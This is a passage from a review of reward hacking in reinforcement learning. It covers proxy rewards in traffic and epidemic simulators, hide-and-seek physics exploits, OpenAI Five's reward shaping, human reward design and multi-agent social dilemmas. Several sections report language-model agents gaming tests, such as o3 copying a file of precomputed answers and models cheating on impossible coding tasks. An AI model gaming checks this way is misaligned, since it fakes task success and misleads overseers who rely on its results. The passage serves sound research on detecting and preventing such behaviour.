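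In the traffic simulator, researchers rounded the policy's chosen acceleration to multiples of a fixed step, then made the step smaller. Finer control left the proxy reward roughly unchanged and lowered the true reward. In the epidemic simulator, testing more of the population gave the policy better information about infections. The proxy reward again stayed about the same, and the true reward fell slightly. Both results differ from the usual case, in which the true reward falls as the proxy reward rises. When many policies score about equally on the proxy, training on the proxy does not favor the ones that also serve the goal.

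Reward hacking occurred even when the proxy reward was positively correlated with the true reward. Pan and colleagues ran each policy 30 times and measured the correlation across the runs, once very early in training and once at the point of highest proxy reward. In most cases it was clearly positive at both points, though lower after training. The exception was the proxy that replaced commute time with speed at the merge, for which the correlation was negative.

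### Trying to detect the change

If harmful behaviour comes without warning, a designer could still try to detect it once it appears. Pan and colleagues designed a test in which a detector receives a trusted policy, which a person has checked and found acceptable, and must judge whether other policies are acceptable or problematic without seeing the true reward. Their detectors ran the unknown policy and measured at regular intervals how differently the trusted policy would have acted in the same situation. They then summarised these differences by their average or range.

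A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing gets 50 per cent. On the speed-for-commute proxy, the two detectors that used averages scored 52.7 and 55.4 per cent, and the one that used the range scored 71.4. The range detector scored 88.1 per cent on the epidemic task but only 57.1 on the traffic scope error, where both average-based detectors scored 74.6.

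The tests were small, with 10 to 23 policies each, and one of the researchers did the labelling. But they do show that a designer who did not already know what kind of failure to expect would have had little basis for choosing a detector.

### Do more capable agents overfit more?

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as systems grew, unless someone found countermeasures. Their networks were tiny by current standards; the trusted policy for the speed-for-commute test had a single hidden layer of four units. Most newer evidence concerns large language models that write code and use tools. It usually measures cheating on a test, whether or not the model was trained on it.

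In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Rogero (2026) finds that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, but calls the results on whether they hack more often mixed. According to the review, a report by the coding-tool company Cursor found that more capable models generally hack more often, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass, showed the same trend except among Anthropic's Claude models. On SpecBench, which uses long coding tasks, more capable models hacked less.

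The review also covers several reports by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In early 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the task in about 80 per cent of its attempts on an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. In June, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had run on the same software tasks, and it did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's abilities. If successful cheating counts as success, a model that cheats more will look more capable, so cheating and capability will seem to rise together even if they are unrelated.

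*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) avoids some of this problem by scoring correctness and cheating separately. It tested 13 models on office-like computing tasks, such as analysing logs or speeding up a program, in an environment with shortcuts available. One task was to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers next to the log and copied them in two steps.

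The rate of such exploits ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Success at the tasks explains little of the difference. Opus 4.5 solved 88.5 per cent of the tasks and o3 solved 87.9 per cent, yet o3 used exploits in 11.8 per cent of its runs. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success rate and exploit rate is about 0.26, which is weak for such a small group.

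The type of training appears to matter more. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 share an architecture and the first stage of training, but R1-Zero then went straight into reinforcement learning, while V3 learned mainly from examples. V3's exploit rate was 0.6 per cent. Thaman points out that all their later training differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the models that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning also had higher exploit rates.

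Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with the same shortcuts but longer honest solutions, typically 23 steps instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for every model, from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent for o3 and from 0 to 1.2 per cent for Opus 4.5, although the increases for the two Claude 4.5 models are too small to be reliable individually. Thaman suggests that a shortcut becomes attractive when it is simpler than the honest solution. If so, greater capability could raise or lower the exploit rate, because a stronger model can find more shortcuts but also needs them less.

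The merge experiment lacked the second effect because no way of merging could earn as much as staying on the ramp, so better driving did not make the exploit less worthwhile. In an ordinary coding task, an honest solution can earn full marks. ImpossibleBench removes that possibility, and more capable models generally cheated more on it, as this account would predict.

A result from *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits less neatly. The study came closer to the design of Pan and colleagues by training models of different sizes on the same flawed reward. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, but the reward depended only on the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusal. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, hacked the reward in 42.6 per cent of its answers, and the largest, with 32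 billion, in 18.3 per cent. Larger size reduced the hacking, but 54.9 per cent of the largest model's answers were still worse than those it gave before this training. Another, larger model judged both comparisons.

Rates from different tests are hard to compare. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted known shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and counted 57.1 per cent of runs by seven leading agents as reward hacking, far above any rate in Thaman's tests. Telling the agents to care about whether the result was valid reduced this by only 6.2 percentage points. In METR's 2025 figures, as Rogero reports them, asking the model not to reward hack had a similarly weak effect on one task, where the hacking rate fell from 80 to 70 per cent.

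The newer evidence supports the 2022 warning that a stronger agent may find an exploit that a weaker one missed, but not a general rule that stronger agents hack more often. Changing the environment had a larger and more consistent effect in Thaman's tests. Hiding the answer files, protecting the scoring code and checking each step cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, with almost no change in the share of tasks solved. These changes work against loopholes in how a test is run. They would not have helped at the merge, where the simulator measured average speed correctly but average speed was the wrong thing to reward.

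### Staying close to ordinary driving

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tried a remedy for that kind of error in the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators. The remedy starts from a base policy, which is an existing, reasonably sensible way of behaving. In traffic, they trained this policy to imitate the Intelligent Driver Model.

Reward hacking can be defined relative to a base policy. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, under which almost any imperfect proxy is hackable. It also excludes rewards that nobody would choose as a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

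Average speed meets this definition because faster traffic is correlated with shorter commutes under ordinary driving. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation between the same two measures, but they compared whole runs of policies in training, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues compared individual moments of human-like driving. The correlation between two rewards depends on the behaviour that generates the data. Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp permanently, so data from their driving contains very little information about what happens when a car does.

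The remedy is to raise the proxy reward while penalising the policy for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for a correlation of r,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, each measured in standard deviations of its reward under that policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. Each combination of situation and action has a ratio, which is its frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency under the base policy. The divergence is the average of these ratios, weighted by frequency under the new policy, minus 1.

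Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 0.9. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. If the policy has to move further from the base policy to get the same proxy gain, so that χ² is 4, the lower bound drops to about −0.38, and the true reward could fall. A car that waits forever on the ramp makes χ² enormous, because it spends nearly all its time in a situation that the base policy rarely produces.

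The usual penalty in language model training compares the actions two policies would choose, not the situations they end up in. Penalizing actions is equivalent to penalizing situations for a model that answers a single prompt, but the two can differ greatly over a long task. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks similar to the base policy at every step, but the small differences accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, no penalty in a broad class based only on actions can guarantee an improvement. How often each policy reaches each situation is harder to calculate, so they trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and used its output to estimate the difference.

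The table gives each method's median true reward over five training runs. Values closer to zero are better. The two rows with penalties show results for the best version and strength of each penalty.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
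| Proxy with penalty on situations | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

(In this glucose test, health was the true reward and the cost of insulin dominated the proxy, which reverses the roles that Pan and colleagues gave them.)

In traffic, the penalty on situations prevented the collapse and recovered about 84 per cent of the difference between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. The simpler penalty on actions did nearly as well. The theoretical advantage of comparing situations is clearer in the other two simulators, where the penalty on actions improved little or not at all on the base policy.

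These figures are favourable because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strengths using the true reward, which a designer using a proxy often cannot measure. With a quarter of the best strength, the traffic result fell to −54.35, almost as bad as with no penalty. Five times the best strength gave −1.85, which still beat the base policy, so in traffic it seems safer to make the penalty too strong than too weak. In the glucose simulator, however, the strongest setting of the method that had worked best there did worse than the base policy.

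The method also depends on a good base policy. If the only way to improve is to do something the base policy never does, the guarantee does not cover it, and even an improvement built from familiar situations can be impossible to certify. The epidemic results suggest how much this can limit improvement. The base policy there imitated a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments had used, and the best penalised policy recovered only about a fifth of the possible improvement. A policy that tightened restrictions in a better but unfamiliar way would have incurred a penalty.

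Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, address cases where no high-performing base policy exists. Their method keeps the designer's proxy and adds a learned correction. It repeatedly trains a policy on the current reward and collects preferences between that policy's runs and those of a reference policy, which may be mediocre. The correction is designed to leave the reward unchanged where the original proxy already ranks two runs correctly, and to fix wrong rankings preferably by lowering the reward for the worse run. This preference assumes that most harmful proxies give too much reward to some bad behaviour, as average speed did to the stopped car.

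On Pan and colleagues' benchmark environments, this approach matched or outperformed the alternatives tested, including learning a reward from comparisons alone. A statistical model supplied the preferences, so the experiments do not show what happens when human judges are systematically wrong, as the people watching the simulated claw were.

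## Hide-and-seek: competing teams and a reward patched by hand

Every agent learns in hide-and-seek, whereas in the traffic simulator one policy learned while the other drivers followed fixed rules. Whatever one team gains, the other loses. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) rewarded simulated agents only for seeing or staying unseen. The agents learned to build forts and break into them, but they also fled the arena and exploited errors in the simulated physics. The researchers dealt with the fleeing by adding a penalty to the reward.

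The researchers hoped that competition in a physical world would produce skills that matter to humans, such as using tools, without anyone having to write a reward for each skill. The agents could therefore play hide-and-seek well and still fall short of this goal, either by playing in a way that made tools unnecessary or by learning tricks that worked only in this game.

### The arena and the reward

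One to three hiders play against one to three seekers. The arena contains three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and walls and rooms that change from game to game. An agent can move, grab a nearby object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees other agents and objects only if they are in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone.

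A game lasts 240 time steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase in which the seekers cannot move and no agent receives any reward. At every later step, a team reward gives each hider 1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Each seeker receives the opposite. An agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square receives −10, which cancels the reward from ten steps of successful hiding.

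All the agents trained by self-play and shared one network, though each acted on its own observations. Six strategies appeared in turn.

| Strategy | Team | Games played by then (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | Start of training |
| Building forts from boxes and walls | Hiders | 25 million |
| Using ramps to jump into the forts | Seekers | 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the arena | Hiders | 110 million |
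| "Surfing" to the fort on top of a box | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes before building | Hiders | Later still |

A seeker surfs by climbing a locked ramp, stepping onto an unlocked box and riding it to the fort. The simulator let agents move themselves even when they weren't touching the floor, so a seeker that gripped the box beneath it moved the box too.

### Why the strategies kept changing

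If the seekers had never learned, a good fort would have earned the hiders nearly the maximum reward, and further training would have changed little. But the seekers were learning too, and once the forts went up, chasing no longer earned them anything. A seeker that happened to get over the wall with a ramp earned far more than usual, so training reinforced the use of ramps. Hiders then lost reward when they left a ramp unguarded. A series of tasks that competing agents create for one another in this way is called an autocurriculum.

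Because the two teams have opposite rewards, a successful strategy always gives the other team an incentive to find a weakness. The reward for exploiting that weakness is the same whether it lies in the strategy, the rules or the simulator. The boat in CoastRunners could keep circling indefinitely because this didn't reduce any other learner's reward. Competition can end an exploit that hurts the opponents if they have some way to respond, but it doesn't correct behaviour that only the designer dislikes.

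The process also needed a lot of training and a varied arena. In a timed test, the standard set-up took 132.3 million games and 34 hours before agents learned to lock ramps. With a quarter as much data in each training update, they never learned to do so. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and fixed the team sizes, only two strategies appeared, and in some of these runs the hiders carried boxes around as shields.

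The teams' scores were a poor guide to what they had learned. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to stop the seekers from surfing, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box. A designer who watched only the reward could not tell whether both teams were improving equally or neither was learning, because the score stays level in both cases.

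### Exploits of the arena and its physics

The hiders' flight from the arena is the clearest case of an incomplete reward. Before the researchers added a penalty for leaving, hiders in rare cases learned to take a box and run with it endlessly, according to the technology site Packt Hub. The box kept them out of sight, so they earned the full reward. The reward did not cover staying in the arena, which the researchers had presumably taken for granted. This defeated the researchers' purpose, because hiders that can run forever don't need forts and give the seekers no reason to learn about ramps. The penalty of −10 kept the agents in the arena. In a simpler version of the game, the researchers also penalised agents for taking objects outside.

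Surfing is harder to classify. The seekers' task was to see the hiders, and surfing seekers did see them, so the error was in the rules of movement, not the reward. The team had predicted hiding, chasing and forts but not surfing, according to Quanta Magazine. Baker and colleagues count surfing among the six stages of skill, and they also list it among the agents' exploits of small inaccuracies in the environment. Both descriptions are fair, because surfing is evidence for their claim that competition can keep producing new strategies, but an agent that relies on it has learned something false about how boxes move.

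Packt Hub describes two more exploits of the physics. Hiders exploited the simulator's handling of contact between objects to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Both behaviours fit the game, since hiders are supposed to deny seekers the ramps and seekers are supposed to get over walls, but they would matter to a designer who wanted skills that work with real objects. The reward depended only on who could see whom, so it gave a real solution no advantage over one that relied on a bug.

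In one variant of the game, the hiders surprised the researchers without exploiting a bug. Three hiders had to protect 50 food pellets from two seekers. Each pellet that a seeker collected gave every seeker a reward of 3 and every hider a reward of −3. The hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with long boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, ready to close the trap once the other two were out of the way. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort over as much food as possible. Trapping the seekers was an excellent way to save food, and the reward omitted only the fort-building that the researchers had hoped to see.

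### Did the agents learn general skills?

Since the reward could not measure progress, Baker and colleagues devised five tests with the same controls and kinds of object as hide-and-seek but different goals. An agent had to:

- watch six boxes disappear behind walls to the left or right, and later report how many had gone each way
- find a box in a set of rooms, lock it and return to its starting point
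- lock four boxes in an order it had to discover, using ramps to move between rooms
- place boxes on one to four marked sites
- build a shelter of boxes around a cylinder.

The researchers compared three starting points for learning these tasks: a network trained on hide-and-seek, one trained by count-based exploration (which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely visited), and one with no earlier training. On the counting test, they froze each network and trained only a small addition that read out the answer.

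The hide-and-seek network did slightly better than the other two on the two locking tasks and the marked sites. It did slightly worse than the exploration network at counting. On the shelter task, it reached the same final score as the untrained network but learned a little more slowly. Each method had only three training runs per task, or six for the marked sites, so small differences deserve little weight.

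The shelter result is the most informative, because these agents had built shelters in millions of games and gained no head start from it. OpenAI acknowledged in its account of the work that the agent could move objects precisely within hide-and-seek but could not use that skill elsewhere with only a little further training. Baker and colleagues suspect that the building skill had become entangled with everything else the network had learned for the game. They attribute the gains on the other tasks to reuse of the network's way of representing its surroundings. They did not test this explanation directly.

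The researchers repeated the tests with networks taken from each of the six stages. On the task of locking a box and returning, performance improved at every stage, and the last network scored 20 per cent higher than the first. On the two building tasks, the stage made almost no difference. A network from the running-and-chasing stage, before any use of tools, learned them about as well as the later ones. Counting ability was best at the first stage and then declined.

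The agents were more flexible when the game itself changed. With four to six hiders instead of at most three, or with three or four ramps instead of two, the hiders' reward fell only gradually, and extra boxes made little difference, so the agents had not merely memorised the training arenas. Their building skills seem to have been specialised to the stated objective, while their memory and navigation carried over better. Even the finding about building is uncertain, because the researchers reset the last layer of each network before the tests, which may have erased some usable skill. All five tests also involved a single agent, so they don't measure how these agents would cope with unfamiliar partners.

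### How OpenAI Five's designers wrote their reward

Unlike the hide-and-seek team, which started with a very simple reward and patched it, another OpenAI team started with a long list of rewards and mostly left it alone. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system for playing a video game in which two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the main building in the other's base. Winning is an easy goal to state and count, but a game lasts about 45 minutes and involves some 20,000 decisions for each hero, so the result alone gives little indication of which decisions mattered.

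The designers therefore added rewards for events that players generally consider good or bad. They chose these at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and later made only minor changes. Some of the amounts were:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
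| Gaining a unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero that gains it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero that kills |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | The hero concerned |

Killing an enemy has a negative reward because the gold and experience from a kill are already rewarded, and the total would otherwise have been too high. The reward for a barracks starts out larger than the reward for winning, but the designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes played. After 45 minutes, a barracks is worth about 0.6 and a win is still worth 5. They introduced this factor because heroes grow much stronger during a game. Without it, late events would have produced most of the reward, and training would have neglected the early stages.

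The designers then subtracted the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward because, according to Berner and colleagues, only one team can win, so whatever helps one side must hurt the other. The subtraction matters particularly in self-play, where two copies of the same policy could otherwise both gain reward by stalling. If all ten heroes put off the end of the game and collect 1,000 extra units of gold each, every hero gains 6 without the subtraction (ignoring the time factor) and 6 − 6 = 0 with it. The subtraction does not correct the relative weights, so if the reward for gold is too high, each team still has too much reason to collect more gold than its opponents.

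The remaining question was how to divide rewards within a team. Berner and colleagues used a setting called team spirit, written τ. If ρᵢ is a hero's own reward and ρ̄ is the average for its team, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

At τ = 0, each hero is rewarded only for its own results, and at τ = 1 all five receive the same reward. Suppose one hero's own reward is 2 and its four teammates' are 0, so the average is 0.4. With τ = 0.3, the successful hero receives 1.52 and each teammate 0.12. With τ = 1, they all receive 0.4. The designers wanted the heroes to play for the team, but a shared reward made credit assignment harder early in training. They raised τ from 0.3 to 1 as training progressed, which let the heroes learn to fight individually first.

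The system beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public, although its opponents abandoned about 44 per cent of the games it won. It used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. These matches tested the system on the real goal, against opponents that had played no part in training, so they are good evidence that the shaped reward did not seriously divert the system from winning. Berner and colleagues think the reward probably influenced the style of play.

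They also ran a small experiment in which the only reward was for winning or losing. The system learned far more slowly but still came to beat a hand-written program consistently. It could therefore learn the game without the extra rewards, which mainly saved training time and perhaps helped it reach a higher level.

### Tuning a reward by trial and error

An often-repeated story from early robot soccer shows how a reward of this kind can fail. The designers rewarded a player for touching the ball because possession is important in soccer. The player learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. The story is usually told as an anecdote without measurements, but the mechanism is the same as with the boat's reappearing targets. Baker and colleagues avoided this problem in one of their tests by giving an agent 5 for locking a box and taking away 5 for unlocking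 it, so repeating the two actions earned nothing.

Most designers find such problems by training an agent, watching it and adjusting the reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92 per cent had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They also investigated whether this process can produce a reward that suits one learning algorithm but fails with others. In that case the reward function itself is overfitted, which is different from an agent overfitting to its reward. They define a reward as overfitted to a training set-up if some alternative reward does worse in that set-up but better across a wider range of set-ups, as judged by the true measure of the task.

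Their test task was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. The true measure is the number of steps, out of 200, in which it is not hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers took nine values for each number and discarded the obviously wrong combinations, which left 5,196 reward functions.

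For each reward function, they trained ten agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ranked the functions by the true measure. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and ranked them again. The rank correlations between the two orders were between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. One reward function produced about 43 to 51 steps without hunger per game with a discount factor of 0.8, but about 2 to 10 with a factor of 0.99. Averages over ten agents are noisy, which lowers such correlations, but a rerun of that example with 1,000 agents per setting confirmed the difference.

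Changing the algorithm had similar effects. Across 107 reward functions that experts wrote by hand, the correlation was below 0.2 for five of the six pairs of algorithms and 0.25 for the sixth. With so few reward functions, most of these correlations are too imprecise to show whether the relation is modest or absent.

The hand-written rewards came from a study of 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task, with a bonus for the best results. Booth and colleagues report two failures:

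- **Wrong task:** 16 of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy was not the intended one when food and water were in opposite corners. When they were in adjacent corners, only five did.
- **Overfitting:** of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layout, 15 had rejected an earlier reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

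The overfitting figure depends on a generous criterion. "Clearly better" meant a gain of 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 training games, or only 4 steps per 200-step game. A gain with any one of the three algorithms was enough. The test also did not account for the algorithm and settings each participant had chosen, so it shows that the final rewards often transferred badly, but not that they were poor choices for the participants' own set-ups. Some differences were much larger than the threshold. With a standard algorithm, one participant's rejected reward produced about 28 steps without hunger per game, while the submitted reward produced about 0.2.

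The wrong-task result is more worrying, because the task was tiny and the true measure was known. Interviews suggested a common cause, as 83 per cent of participants chose numbers by asking how good each state was, while only 30 per cent remarked on how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty only, 0.3 for being hungry only and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which collects 0.3 repeatedly without the risk of becoming thirsty on the way to the food, even though the ranking of states looks reasonable. Nearly all participants added intermediate rewards of this sort, although every available algorithm could have learned from the true measure alone.

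### When a patch is enough

The boundary penalty in hide-and-seek was a successful patch because the failure was easy to see, everyone agreed it was a failure, and one condition covered it. OpenAI Five's designers could also check their corrections against the number of games won. Patching becomes less reliable when a penalty forbids one form of a behaviour but the reward still favours the behaviour itself.

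To keep hiders close to the food, the food game penalised them for going too near the wall after the preparation phase. They trapped the seekers anyway, after about 70 billion time steps of training. When the researchers removed the penalty, the trap appeared in half that time, and one hider stayed inside it with the seekers. When they applied the penalty throughout the game, the hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner, which took twice as long to learn as the trap in the original version. None of the three versions produced the large fort.

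Rewarding the desired result worked better, but not in every environment. In another variant, hiders earned extra reward for eating food while the whole team was hidden, and they learned to build their forts around it. The researchers then made each eaten pellet reappear elsewhere in a central square, so that only a fort around the whole square would secure the food. The hiders eventually built such a fort when the square was one-fifth as wide as the arena, but when it was one-quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. The reward was the same in both cases, so designers need to test even a well-chosen addition to the reward in the environment where the agents will use it.

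In self-play, the opponents are part of the training set-up and they change, a complication that Booth and colleagues' single-agent experiments could not show. A reward that a designer has adjusted until it works against the current opponents may fail against later ones, just as a fort stopped working once the seekers had learned about ramps. Each correction to the reward also changes what both teams learn next, so the designer has to look for new failures every time.

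The reward-repair method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) automates part of this work. They tested it in environments with a single learner, so the results do not show whether the corrections would still work against opponents that adapt to them. For faults in the environment, such as the ramp exploits, it is better to fix the simulator, much as Thaman's changes to the test environment worked for language models. Someone still has to find the loopholes, and competing agents are often better at that than their designers.

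Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explores constraints as a more direct way to specify behaviour. A designer who uses a penalty has to guess an amount, such as −10, that outweighs whatever the agent could gain. With a constraint, the designer sets a limit on the behaviour, and the training method has to find a policy that respects it. That would suit a rule such as staying in the arena, but the designer must still think of the rule. Roy concludes that no single method solves reward specification and that the choice depends on the application.

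Booth and colleagues recommend writing two versions of the reward, one that defines the task and one that can be adjusted to help a particular algorithm learn. OpenAI Five did roughly the same, using a shaped reward for training and games won as the test. In hide-and-seek, the visibility reward defined the game but not the skills the researchers wanted, and they needed five further tasks to find out how few of those skills transferred.

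## Harvesting and commuting: individual rewards that defeat the group

Hide-and-seek set two teams against each other by design, but most groups of agents share some interests and compete over others. Their individual rewards can lead them to a result that nobody wants, as in the prisoner's dilemma. *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* (Kwon, Agapiou et al., 2023) illustrates this with four drivers who each want a short commute.

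### A free road that lengthens every journey

The drivers travel from S to E through either A or B. The segments from S to A and from B to E are narrow and take 10 minutes per car on them, so if three cars use one, each needs 30 minutes. The segments from A to E and from S to B take 45 minutes regardless of traffic. With two drivers on each route, everyone needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. A driver can use both narrow segments and avoid the 45-minute roads.

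| Routes chosen | Commutes (minutes) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Two through A, two through B | 65 each | 65 |
| One driver leaves the A route for the shortcut | 50 for that driver; 65, 75 and 75 for the others | 66.25 |
| All four take the shortcut | 80 each | 80 |
| One of the four goes back to the A route | 85 for that driver; 70 for the others | 73.75 |

The first driver to switch saves 15 minutes. The others follow, because a narrow segment never takes more than 40 minutes and the road it replaces always takes 45. Once all four use the shortcut, a driver who goes back loses 5 minutes, so this is an equilibrium. Going back would also save each of the other three 10 minutes, but the driver's reward does not include that saving.

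This is Braess's paradox. Each driver's reward leaves out the delay that the driver causes the others, although no driver exploits a loophole. The price of anarchy, which is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, is 80/65 here, or about 1.23. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020) say in *D3C* that real cities have the same problem, and cite New York's 2009 decision to close Broadway near Times Square to relieve congestion.

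### Dilemmas that take many steps

A driver in this example makes one choice, but in most tasks, cooperating means carrying out a long series of actions that an agent first has to learn. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) defines a game as a sequential social dilemma if some of its policies count as cooperating, others count as defecting, and their average returns have the structure of a social dilemma. A player must earn a higher return when both players cooperate than when both defect, or than when the player cooperates and the partner defects. Players must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed, when defecting against a cooperator earns a higher return than cooperating, or fear, when defecting is the better reply to a defector.

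In Gathering, one of their games, two agents each earn 1 for every apple they pick. An agent can also fire a beam that removes the other from the game for a while after two hits. Hitting the other agent earns nothing, but the agents still learned to fire often when apples were scarce or when removal lasted a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful. The aggression came from the individual rewards for apples, since an agent without a rival can pick them all.

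Clean Up adds work that somebody has to do for the group. In the version that Kwon and colleagues used, seven agents earn rewards for eating apples in an orchard. Waste collects in a nearby river. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and above a certain level they stop growing. Agents can remove the waste, but they earn nothing for it and can't eat apples while they are at the river.

Agents with individual rewards do very badly at this game. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) reports that five such agents failed to reach a good outcome for the group. In the *SocialJax* version (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), such agents had an average return of 0. Each episode in the 2018 version starts with slightly too much waste for any apples to grow, so the agents earn nothing until one of them cleans. The cleaner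 then waits for apples that others may eat. Guo and colleagues found that apples grow in their version only after at least three agents clean, so an agent that cleans alone gets no benefit even later.

Hughes and colleagues subtracted a penalty from an agent's reward whenever it had recently earned more than the others. They compare this penalty to guilt. Groups of five such agents produced many more apples, with two agents doing most of the cleaning. The penalty also improved learning, because it reached a freeloading agent immediately, long before the orchard ran out. When the researchers delayed it, the benefit disappeared. A penalty for earning less than others, comparable to envy, did not help in Clean Up. A weakness that matters outside the laboratory is that nearly all the agents must have the guilt penalty, because agents without it can exploit those that do.

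### High output from permanent cleaners

A team reward is a more direct remedy. If every agent's reward is the total number of apples eaten, cleaning increases the cleaner's own reward. Gemp and colleagues trained five agents this way, and training always ended with three eating apples while two cleaned the river and ate nothing. With seven agents, Kwon and colleagues found two or three permanent cleaners.

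The team reward depends only on the total number of apples eaten. It is 60 whether three agents eat 20 apples each or all five eat 12, so the reward does not favor the fairer arrangement. Permanent roles may well be faster, since no agent spends time walking between the river and the orchard.

Whether this is a fault depends on the designer's goal. If the agents are all one company's robots, it doesn't matter which of them clean, but if each agent acts for a different person, the people whose agents clean receive nothing. Kwon and colleagues raise the same objection to rewarding every car according to the city's average commute, because they assume that passengers want their own journeys to be short.

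Hughes and colleagues also object that agents trained on a team reward are "by definition overfitting to the outcomes of their co-players". An agent that has only ever harvested depends on others to clean, and it may have no useful policy when they are gone. Hughes and colleagues did not test this argument.

### Learning how much reward to share

Many reward schemes lie between individual rewards and a team reward. OpenAI Five's designers moved from individual rewards towards a team reward by raising the team-spirit setting by hand. In D3C (decentralized, differentiable, dynamic compromise), the agents learn how much to share and with whom.

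The shares form a matrix in which row i lists the fraction of agent i's reward that goes to each agent, including itself. Each row adds up to 1, so sharing doesn't change the total reward, a property called budget balance. For example, if a harvester keeps 0.7 of its reward, gives 0.3 to a cleaner, and eats ten apples, the harvester trains on a reward of 7 and the cleaner on a reward of 3.

Each agent starts by keeping 99 per cent of its own reward. From time to time it tries a small random change to its row for a random number of training steps. If its results get worse during the trial, it moves its row in the opposite direction. Otherwise it leaves the row as it was. Nobody can compute the true price of anarchy in a large game, so Gemp and colleagues derive this rule from an upper bound that an agent can estimate near its current policy.

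The road network shows how much reward sharing a dilemma may need. Let each driver put weight w on its own commute and divide the rest equally among the other three. A driver in the 80-minute jam who goes back to the A route loses 5 minutes and saves the others 30 in total, so going back is worthwhile if 5w < 10(1 − w), or w below about 0.67. Keeping the best outcome, the even split, requires more sharing. A driver who leaves it for the shortcut gains 15 minutes and adds 20 to the others' total, so the shortcut is unattractive only if 15w < 20(1 − w)/3, or w below about 0.31. Equal sharing is w = 0.25, so to keep the even split, drivers have to care about one another's commutes almost as much as their own.

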